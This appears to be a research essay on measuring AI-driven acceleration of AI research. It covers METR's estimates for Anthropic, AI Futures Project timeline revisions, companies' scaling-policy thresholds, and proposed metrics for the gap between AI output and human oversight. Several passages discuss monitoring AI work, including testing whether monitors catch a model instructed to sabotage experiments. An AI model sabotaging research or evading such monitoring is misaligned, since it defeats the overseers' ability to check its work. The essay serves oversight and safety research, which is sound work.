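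The index is the best candidate for an early warning. After Claude Mythos Preview came out, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asked whether the model's jump on the index was the start of a faster trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd recommended watching Anthropic's index in particular. His best guess was that it contained more agentic and coding tasks than Epoch's, and he thought those skills mattered more for AI's ability to improve AI. With the earlier of Anthropic's two break dates, the April slope was 1.86 times the old one, almost the same as METR's 1.9 in November. But in April it was too early to rule out a one-off jump.

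The trials gave the least warning, although they were the only measure with a proper comparison group. By the time AI was probably speeding developers up, too many of them refused to work without it, and METR called the method unreliable.

### What forecasters had expected

Forecasters who followed these measurements closely still underestimated the change. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. This was a significant reason why its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put that point three to five years later than its previous model had.

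The project moved its dates closer again in April, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Most of their reasons concerned time horizons. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%, for similar reasons. Both changes were based more on what models could do than on any measurement of uplift.

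By August the project preferred to forecast from coding uplift. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave median dates for the Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Forecasts based on uplift, time horizons and company revenue gave quite similar dates, which the three forecasters found somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Less than three months after the update, the project concluded from METR's assessment that AI was speeding up progress by at least that much.

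The comparison with *AI 2027*, the project's scenario of rapid automation, changed just as abruptly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative metrics was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised this to 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the speedup due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true because the estimate of overall progress averages many metrics, while the November estimate concerns only one.

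### Late data, misreading or an overestimate

Late data explain only part of the miss. By August, forecasters already had the fourfold gain from Anthropic's poll and the eightfold rise in code. Greenblatt's formula converts a fourfold uplift into a 1.76-fold speedup in overall progress, about what the project inferred in November. The poll result therefore implied roughly the later estimate, but forecasters had discounted it.

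They had good reasons to discount it, but it was hard to know by how much. Kokotajlo settled on a coding uplift of 2x. He treated the 1.04x from METR's follow-up trial as roughly a lower bound, and also considered Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for all AI R&D labour. By Greenblatt's formula, a labour uplift of 1.7x makes overall progress only 1.23 times as fast.

Rapid growth after August is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A 1.7-fold speedup requires an uplift of about 3.7. If uplift rose from 1.7 to 3.7 in three months, the gain over having no AI rose from 0.7 to 2.7, doubling about every six weeks. Kokotajlo had assumed a doubling every five months. Either the August estimate was too low, the November one is too high, or the formula is wrong.

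Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that it is too high. METR did not rule out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments, and Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more computing power. By Greenblatt's formula, having twice the trend level of experimental compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if uplift stayed the same.

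This would lower the uplift needed for a twofold pace from 5.3 to about 3. An uplift of 3 would by itself give a speedup of about 1.55. That is a large correction, but AI's contribution would still be well above what Greenblatt had expected for the year. And if Anthropic bought more experimental compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI would also have indirectly caused the part of the speedup that came from the added compute.

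Tadepalli also doubts that researchers are working seven times as fast, a figure he had used in an earlier analysis. If they were, he calculates, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. His numbers fit the assumption that output rises with the square root of headcount, so matching a sevenfold speedup takes 49 times as many people. On the same assumption, the median answer in OpenAI's survey, a loss of 40% of headcount, implies that agents make people only about 1.3 times as fast (the square root of 1/0.6). That would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

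However, Tadepalli describes the question as a choice between frontier AI and GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. The 1.3 figure, which comes from a different company, is therefore the gain over GPT-5.2 rather than over having no AI. His point about Google DeepMind is harder to answer. Google DeepMind's public models caught up considerably during 2026, although its research automation results looked closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. If progress depended mainly on AI uplift, a laboratory with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind.

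The forecasters probably gave too little weight to the staff reports, and METR's estimate of AI's share may also be somewhat high. A speedup due to AI of around 1.5 would fit most of the evidence and would still be surprising, though less so than 1.7.

### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. At that point, AI researchers alone would be worth more to a company than the best human team without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the change. The project used several methods:

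| Method | Main assumption | SAR date |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported uplift | Staff reports keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of work at each level of automation | Anthropic's recent trend continues | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each new point adds a larger factor than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Research judgement | The recent faster pace continues without accelerating | July or September 2027 |
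| Filtered AI Futures Model | The model is sound, and AI now speeds up progress 1.7 times | February 2027 |

Extrapolating self-reported uplift gives the latest date. The project's August forecast for the Automated Coder shows how this kind of calculation works. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the gain over having no AI, doubles at a constant rate:

months left = D × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U − 1)]

U is uplift now, U* is the uplift at the milestone, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo used 2, 20 and 5, which give 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, and so a date of May 2028. Starting from the 4x in Anthropic's poll would give September 2027. In November the project extrapolated reported labour uplift to SAR, a more demanding milestone. It noted that the resulting date could be too early if staff reports are too high, or too late if growth is faster than exponential.

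Extrapolating the share of work that AI leads avoids asking people how productive they feel, but the projected date depends on the shape of the curve. A straight line through Claude's shares for February and August reaches 100% around February 2028. An S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle, reaches 99% around June 2027. The project's date of late 2027 lies between the two. AI leading the work also doesn't mean that it has replaced people, since a person still supervises.

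Uplift has recently been rising faster than the index. Extrapolating uplift per index point reflects this, and gives December 2027 if the self-reports are accurate. If there was no meaningful automation a year earlier, all of the speedup happened within twelve months, and the date moves to July.

These methods all extend a trend and leave out the further speedup that better AI would bring. The filtered model includes that speedup, which is one reason its date is so much earlier. The project started with its existing model, which simulates many possible futures with different parameter values, and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Of 1,000 futures from Kokotajlo's August version, fewer than 40 would have had a speedup that large. The remaining futures are unusual in other ways too. In the median one, AI already had the research judgement of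 a median researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with models' near-chance scores on choosing between safety proposals, although models may be much better at judging experiments with quick, checkable results.

The filter also treats 1.7 as if it were known. Filtering for about 1.2, the speedup attributable to AI at the low end of METR's estimate, would keep much slower futures. When the project also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because most of the remaining futures had larger speedups.

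The methods depend heavily on data from Anthropic and from the same few months, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent confirmation would be. If something temporary sped up Anthropic in 2026, most of them would be wrong for the same reason. Three methods agreed in August, and a large revision still followed in November.

### A simpler model and a later date

In February 2026, Kwa published a model with eight parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that people do only the tasks AI can't, and that those tasks set the pace. If AI can do a fraction f of the work, then

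uplift = 1 / (1 − f)

so automating half of the work gives an uplift of 2, and automating 99% gives an uplift of 100. The fraction f follows an S-shaped curve in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Substituting that curve into the formula gives

uplift − 1 = (E / E₅₀)^v

where E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half of the work, and v is how readily better models turn into more automation. While effective compute grows at a steady rate, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate, just as in the AI Futures Project's simple forecast.

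Most of the disagreement is therefore about the doubling time. Kwa assumed that computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, or 13-fold together. With his range for v, the gain over having no AI doubles every 5 to 14 months, or about every nine months in the middle of the range. Only the shortest doubling time in that range matches Kokotajlo's five months. Kwa also started from an uplift of just 1.33 to 2 in January 2026.

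If uplift had reached 3.7 by November 2026, reaching 100 would take another 5.2 doublings. That puts 99% automation in early 2029 if each doubling takes five months and in late 2030 if each takes nine. A single measurement of uplift, even an accurate one, therefore leaves the date very uncertain. Repeated measurements would narrow the range, and Kwa lists several uplift studies over time among the ways to estimate v. He couldn't check the model against the past because there was hardly any automation before 2025, which also makes the fourth premise difficult to test.

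Kwa made the model deliberately conservative. It never reaches full automation, and it lacks the separate term for research judgement that speeds up the later stages in the AI Futures Model. He still thought any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people slowed it down.

### Replies to the November forecast

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at not far below 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown. He worries that some people are overreacting, though he thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier.

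Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the forecast into two questions: how soon AI will fully automate AI research, and whether progress will then keep accelerating. He updated strongly towards earlier automation but only moderately towards continued acceleration. He thinks a roughly twofold speedup from labour alone rules out the strongest claims that limited computing power holds research back, though it could still become a bottleneck later. That conclusion assumes that experimental compute stayed near its trend, which Tadepalli disputes. Tadepalli adds that evidence about automating AI research is of little use for predicting how quickly AI would then match experts in other fields, where it may need data that is slow to collect.

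### Why acceleration shortens the notice

A warning gives less notice if what it measures also speeds up the event. Suppose that when a warning appears, full automation is two years away at the old pace of progress. If AI has doubled the pace and it stays there, automation is 12 months away. If the pace is instead 2, 3, 4 and then 5 times the old one over successive quarters of the remaining work, those quarters take 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months, or 7.7 months in all.

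| Pace after the warning | Months of notice | Months left if publication takes three |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 24 | 21 |
| Twice the old pace | 12 | 9 |
| Rising from 2 to 5 times the old pace | 7.7 | 4.7 |

A three-month delay uses up an eighth of the notice in the first case and nearly two fifths in the last. Cotra thinks acceleration could compound in this way, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Progress need not be that fast, because new ideas also become harder to find, but someone planning a response can't count on the slower case.

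A company that waits for signs of fully automated research may also miss the period when a warning would be most useful. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected that the report's argument overlooked how much research might speed up before AI could fully automate it.

Actual delays have varied widely. In September, Anthropic published its August figure for the share of work Claude leads, while METR's follow-up trial took about six months to produce its first results. Anthropic's August risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July. On 5 November, 16 weeks after that date, METR published its view that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. At twice the old pace, 16 weeks would bring as much progress as 32 weeks did before.

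Redaction adds to the delay, because outsiders who can't check a finding may reasonably wait for more evidence. It can also hide the size of a change. The public wording of Anthropic's August report, "not yet by a factor of 2", could have meant 1.2 or 1.9. The private estimate that Brinsa describes was just below 2. Also in August, the AI Futures Project published the model in which a speedup of 1.7 by November was very unlikely.

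## Which readings would show the window opening or closing

A measurement is more useful as a warning if people decide beforehand which value should make them act. AI companies have set such thresholds for the pace of AI research. The automation window also depends on how much alignment research AI can do and whether people can check it, and no company seems to have set a threshold for either.

### Thresholds for AI speedup

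Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. It belongs to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and covers how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The policy's name for the threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the current definition, Anthropic reaches it when two conditions hold:

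1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The cause is plausibly AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

*AI hallucinating misleading information*, a blog post about Anthropic's August risk report, states the test more briefly as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

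In early November, Anthropic said in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, because METR found that the pace had roughly doubled. Whether she is right depends partly on the baseline. METR's baseline included a slow stretch, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. Suppose Anthropic's index rose by an average of 15 points a year before October 2025, but by 18 a year in its fastest sustained stretch. A new pace of 29 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the fastest sustained rate.

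Whether the definition is met also depends on how much of the doubling AI has to cause. METR's estimates imply that AI alone produced a speedup of about 1.7 times. That meets the definition as Cotra summarises it, because AI is plausibly the main cause of a doubling, but it would not meet a stricter test in which AI had to double the pace by itself. Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" seems closer to the stricter test.

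The definition has also changed. Anthropic clarified it in April 2026 after readers pointed out unclear wording, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold among the changes since the previous report. Clearer wording is welcome, but a company that revises a threshold while approaching it should also report where it stands under the old wording, so that readers can tell whether a different result comes from the models or the new definition.

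OpenAI set a much higher bar in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist, or if it let OpenAI make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. It reached the lower "High" level if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had one level for AI that had substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates, and another for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost.

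Reaching OpenAI's "Critical" level means making progress in a fifth of the time, or at five times the pace. By Greenblatt's formula, that takes a researcher uplift of about 34, compared with 5.3 for a doubling of the pace. A company could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold long before it passed OpenAI's, even with identical models and data. Google DeepMind doesn't quantify "substantially", so outsiders would find it hard to show that the company had crossed that level. All of these thresholds concern the speed of AI research or the abilities of the models doing it, so a company could cross any of them whether its alignment research was going well or badly.

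### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not support it, and would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. The staff survey provided little evidence either way, for the reasons already described.

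Later evidence persuaded METR. METR's own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, offer finer-grained answers and report other evidence that would change earlier, and Anthropic planned some revisions in response. In the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence but still found the case inadequate.

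The lack of public reports was decent evidence about Opus 4.6 because many people outside Anthropic had used it. A similar lack would provide no evidence about a model that only Anthropic's staff can use. By August the company had such a model, Model 2, so METR needed evidence from inside the company.

Anthropic's August report rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, finds noticeably less confidence in the rating than before. Anthropic's most concrete tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the top for the tests to register further improvement. Anthropic also cited early signs of acceleration as a reason for its lower confidence.

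METR again agreed that the risk was low, this time with access to internal data, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by 15 July. These judgements are compatible, because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high. Crossing it while risk is still low means the threshold worked as intended, provided that the company recognises the crossing and responds.

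The 1.97 that Brinsa reports comes from only one of Anthropic's indicators, and it is too close to 2 for the difference to be meaningful. If the error were as large as the one METR gave for its index estimate (1.5 to 2.8), the true value would have nearly an even chance of being above 2. A single cut-off therefore needs a rule for uncertain cases, such as acting once the chance of having crossed it exceeds 25%.

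The choice of dates makes this harder still. 凤凰网's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives index scores of 158.91 for Mythos Preview, 161.29 for Mythos 5 and 162.79 for Model 2. The best score rose by 3.9 points in the little over three months from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April to the report's cut-off in July, or about 14 points a year, which is no faster than the old pace. Someone who looked only at those months would see no acceleration, while METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration by starting in October 2025 and including later models.

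The same news report gives results from CoBench, a test built from Anthropic's real research tasks. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them, 8 points more than Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's researchers succeeded on 85%. Three more gains of that size would take the models past the researchers' score. Anthropic said its models had not yet replaced its research scientists and engineers, particularly the more senior ones. CoBench is more useful here than a saturated test because the human score shows how much of the gap remains. It would be more useful for judging the automation window if Anthropic published separate scores for alignment tasks.

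*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. METR's August review only partly remedies this, because it depended on access that Anthropic chose to give.

### What Chan and colleagues propose to measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Several concern what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. By oversight they mean people understanding the work and exercising informed control over it. AI can narrow the gap by freeing researchers' time for review or helping them review, but it can also widen it by producing more work than people can read or making mistakes that are harder to notice.

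One metric tracks how researchers spend their time. Software would sort what is on a researcher's screen into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, directing AI and reviewing its output. A large shift from doing research to directing and reviewing AI would be strong evidence of automation. The hours also show how much checking researchers do. If a researcher used to spend ten hours a week reviewing agents' work and now spends four while the agents produce twice as much, each piece of work gets a fifth of the review time it did before. The software can't detect whether a researcher is concentrating, and many employees would object to having it on their computers.

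Capital share is spending on computing power as a percentage of all spending on AI research. A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers has a capital share of 75%. If AI took over more of the work and the company's spending on computing doubled, the share would rise to 86%. It would rise just as much if the company spent the same extra money on a larger training run. Chan and colleagues therefore also want companies to report how they use their computing power, because automation should increase the fraction used to run AI internally.

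Other metrics test oversight directly. A company could instruct a model to sabotage experiments in a copy of its research environment and record how often its monitoring catches the attempt. This measures whether the company would notice sabotage, but not whether a model would try it unprompted. Companies could also randomly sample AI's work, such as code changes or analyses of experiments, and record the defects found, how serious they were and how long they took to find. They would need to split the results by how closely people had reviewed the work, because a fall in known defects could otherwise mean either better work or more careless reviewers.

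Chan and colleagues suggest comparing safety and capabilities research by starting with staff surveys and tests of AI on research tasks, with separate results for each field. Randomised comparisons would be more reliable but cost much more. They note that existing tests mostly cover software engineering, and ask for more tests of how well AI chooses research ideas and performs safety tasks such as interpretability.

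| Metric | What a company would record | What was public by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research ability | Test scores for safety and capabilities tasks | Scores from Anthropic and METR, mostly on tasks with checkable answers |
| Staff-reported gains | Productivity with AI, by team and type of task | Anthropic's and OpenAI's results, without a safety–capabilities comparison |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research, directing AI and reviewing it | No regular figures |
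| Use of computing power | Shares for training, experiments and internal AI use | Growth in OpenAI's internal use of coding models |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | No regular figures |
| Defects in AI's work | Defect rates at each level of human review | One test of Anthropic's AI code reviewer on past bugs |
| AI in major decisions | AI's part in choosing research agendas, training runs and releases | No regular figures |

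Companies publish test scores and staff surveys, which Chan and colleagues rate as the least sensitive information on their list. The gaps include AI's role in major decisions, which they rate as highly sensitive, and defect rates, which they rate as moderately to highly sensitive, because such figures could reveal a company's strategy or embarrass it. Those same figures would show whether people were losing track of the research. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the sensitive metrics confidentially, perhaps publishing only totals for the industry. That would reduce embarrassment, but a total could hide one company whose oversight was much worse than the others'.

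### Six signals to follow

The table below applies these metrics to the automation window. Signals marked "Inferred" follow from the argument about the window rather than from a published proposal.

| Signal | Basis | Latest value | Likely false alarm | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening: AI's judgement of alignment research nears human level | Test is published; its use as a signal is inferred | 60% agreement with experts, against an estimated 77% for people; newer models near or below chance | Models learn the experts' preferences without predicting results any better | Independent evaluators, with new proposals each time |
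| Opening: more checked alignment results per researcher | Inferred | No published value | Teams split results into smaller pieces or choose easier problems | Laboratories, with outside researchers repeating a sample |
| Opening: review keeps pace with AI's output | Chan and colleagues | No published rate; Anthropic describes human code review as a bottleneck | Reviewers get faster by reading less | Companies, from time records and defect samples |
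| Closing: overall progress speeds up more than alignment output | Chan and colleagues propose the comparison | About 2 for overall progress at Anthropic; no value for alignment | A one-off jump in the index, or a change in how evaluators calculate it | Evaluators with access to internal data |
| Closing: unreviewed work grows | Chan and colleagues | No published value | Growth in throwaway code that nobody needs to review | Companies, from their logs |
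| Closing: companies keep their best models internal | Inferred | Anthropic had no plan in August to release Model 2 | An ordinary delay before release, or a model built only for internal tasks | Companies, by reporting when staff first get each model |

Three of the six signals have no published value, and a fourth is missing half of the comparison, so nobody outside the companies can currently tell whether the window is opening or closing. The companies may not know either.

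Judgement is the easiest of the opening signals to track, but the existing 92 pairs of proposals are enough to detect only a large improvement. About 270 pairs would measure a score near the human level to within five percentage points. Evaluators would need new pairs for each round, because developers could otherwise train models on the published answers, deliberately or not. Carrying out a few of the proposals would also help, because a model's agreement with experts would be weaker evidence of good judgement if the proposals it chose turned out no better than the ones it rejected.

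The number of alignment results means little unless someone outside the team repeats each result or tries it on a different model. Suppose ten researchers produce 20 results in a year, of which 15 hold up. With better agents, they produce 60 the next year, of which 24 hold up. Their output has tripled, but the number of sound results per researcher has risen by only 60%, from 1.5 to 2.4. The share that holds up has also fallen from 75% to 40%, so a colleague who relies on one of their results is now more likely than not to be misled.

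Whether an alarm set at 2 for overall progress goes off could depend on the choice of statistical method. Lorica notes that METR's estimate for Anthropic varied widely with how METR analysed the benchmarks. Fixing the method in advance and publishing the result every quarter would avoid much of this problem. But even a perfect figure for capabilities would not be enough to measure relative uplift, which also requires a figure for alignment.

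Unreviewed work should be weighted by how much depends on it. Never reading the code that decides whether a model passed a safety test is much riskier than never reading the code behind a quick plot. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies list which actions AI systems may take without human approval. Such a list could be the earliest signal, because a company has to grant permission before the unreviewed work begins, unless staff ignore the rules. Chan and colleagues also recommend reading metrics together. More AI involvement in major decisions would be a serious concern if the defect rate were also rising.

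If companies keep their best models internal, the window could close first for people outside those companies. Alignment researchers at universities and non-profits would have to use weaker AI than that available to the capabilities researchers whose systems they study. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to hold Model 2 back but was not slowing development broadly. But a company may have good safety reasons not to release a model, and its own alignment team can still use it.

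A company's stated release plan is also a weak signal. Anthropic said in April that it didn't intend to release Mythos Preview publicly, but 凤凰网 points out that it then opened a limited programme for selected users and later released Fable 5. A better measure would be the delay between staff getting a model and the public getting one as good. A four-month delay leaves outsiders about 5 index points behind at Anthropic's old pace of progress and nearly 10 at twice that pace.

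### When both sets of signals rise together

Opening and closing signals may well rise at the same time, since better agents would help with alignment research, speed up capabilities research and produce more work than people can review. Consider a laboratory with these invented figures:

| Reading | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress, compared with no AI | 2x | 3x |
| Alignment output, compared with no AI | 1.5x | 3x |
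| Share of alignment output that people check | 90% | 60% |
| Checked alignment output, compared with no AI | 1.35x | 1.8x |
| Unchecked alignment output, compared with all output without AI | 0.15x | 1.2x |

It could be seen as good news that alignment output has doubled, that checked output has risen by a third, and that alignment has caught up with capabilities, with both now three times as fast as without AI. But overall progress has sped up by half, which is more than the rise in checked output, and unchecked output has grown eightfold.

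The window is a race between the two kinds of research, so the most informative figure is how much checked alignment work the laboratory does for each step in capabilities:

checked alignment work per step = (alignment output × share checked) / overall progress

This falls from (1.5 × 0.9)/2 = 0.675 to (3 × 0.6)/3 = 0.6. In the time the laboratory takes to make what used to be a year's progress in capabilities, it will do 0.6 years' worth of checked alignment work instead of 0.675. If only checked work counts, the window is closing slightly, even though alignment research has sped up.

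But some of the unchecked work is probably sound, and there is now a lot of it. If q is the share that is sound and the rest does no harm, next year is better than this year when

0.6 + 0.4q > 0.675 + 0.075q

which is true if q is above about 23%. Unsound results may do harm, however, because people will build on them or cite them as evidence that a model is safe. If each unsound result cancels out one sound result, q has to be above about 62%.

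The laboratory could estimate q, the share of unchecked results that are sound, by thoroughly reviewing a random sample of them, much as Chan and colleagues propose for AI's work in general. If 40 out of 50 were sound, the 95% confidence interval for q would run from about 67% to 89%, and the window would be opening even on the harsher assumption. If only 20 were sound, the interval would run from about 28% to 54%, and whether the window was opening would depend on how much harm the unsound results do.

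If the sample shows that most of the unchecked work is unsound, the laboratory could hold agents back until reviewers catch up, or move people from producing results to checking them. Raising the checked share from 60% to 68% would bring checked work per step back to this year's level. If overall progress then accelerated to 4x with alignment output still at 3x, the laboratory would have to check 90% of its alignment results to stay at that level. Beyond 4.4x, checking every result would no longer be enough, and the laboratory could keep the window from closing only by doing more alignment research or slowing down capabilities research.
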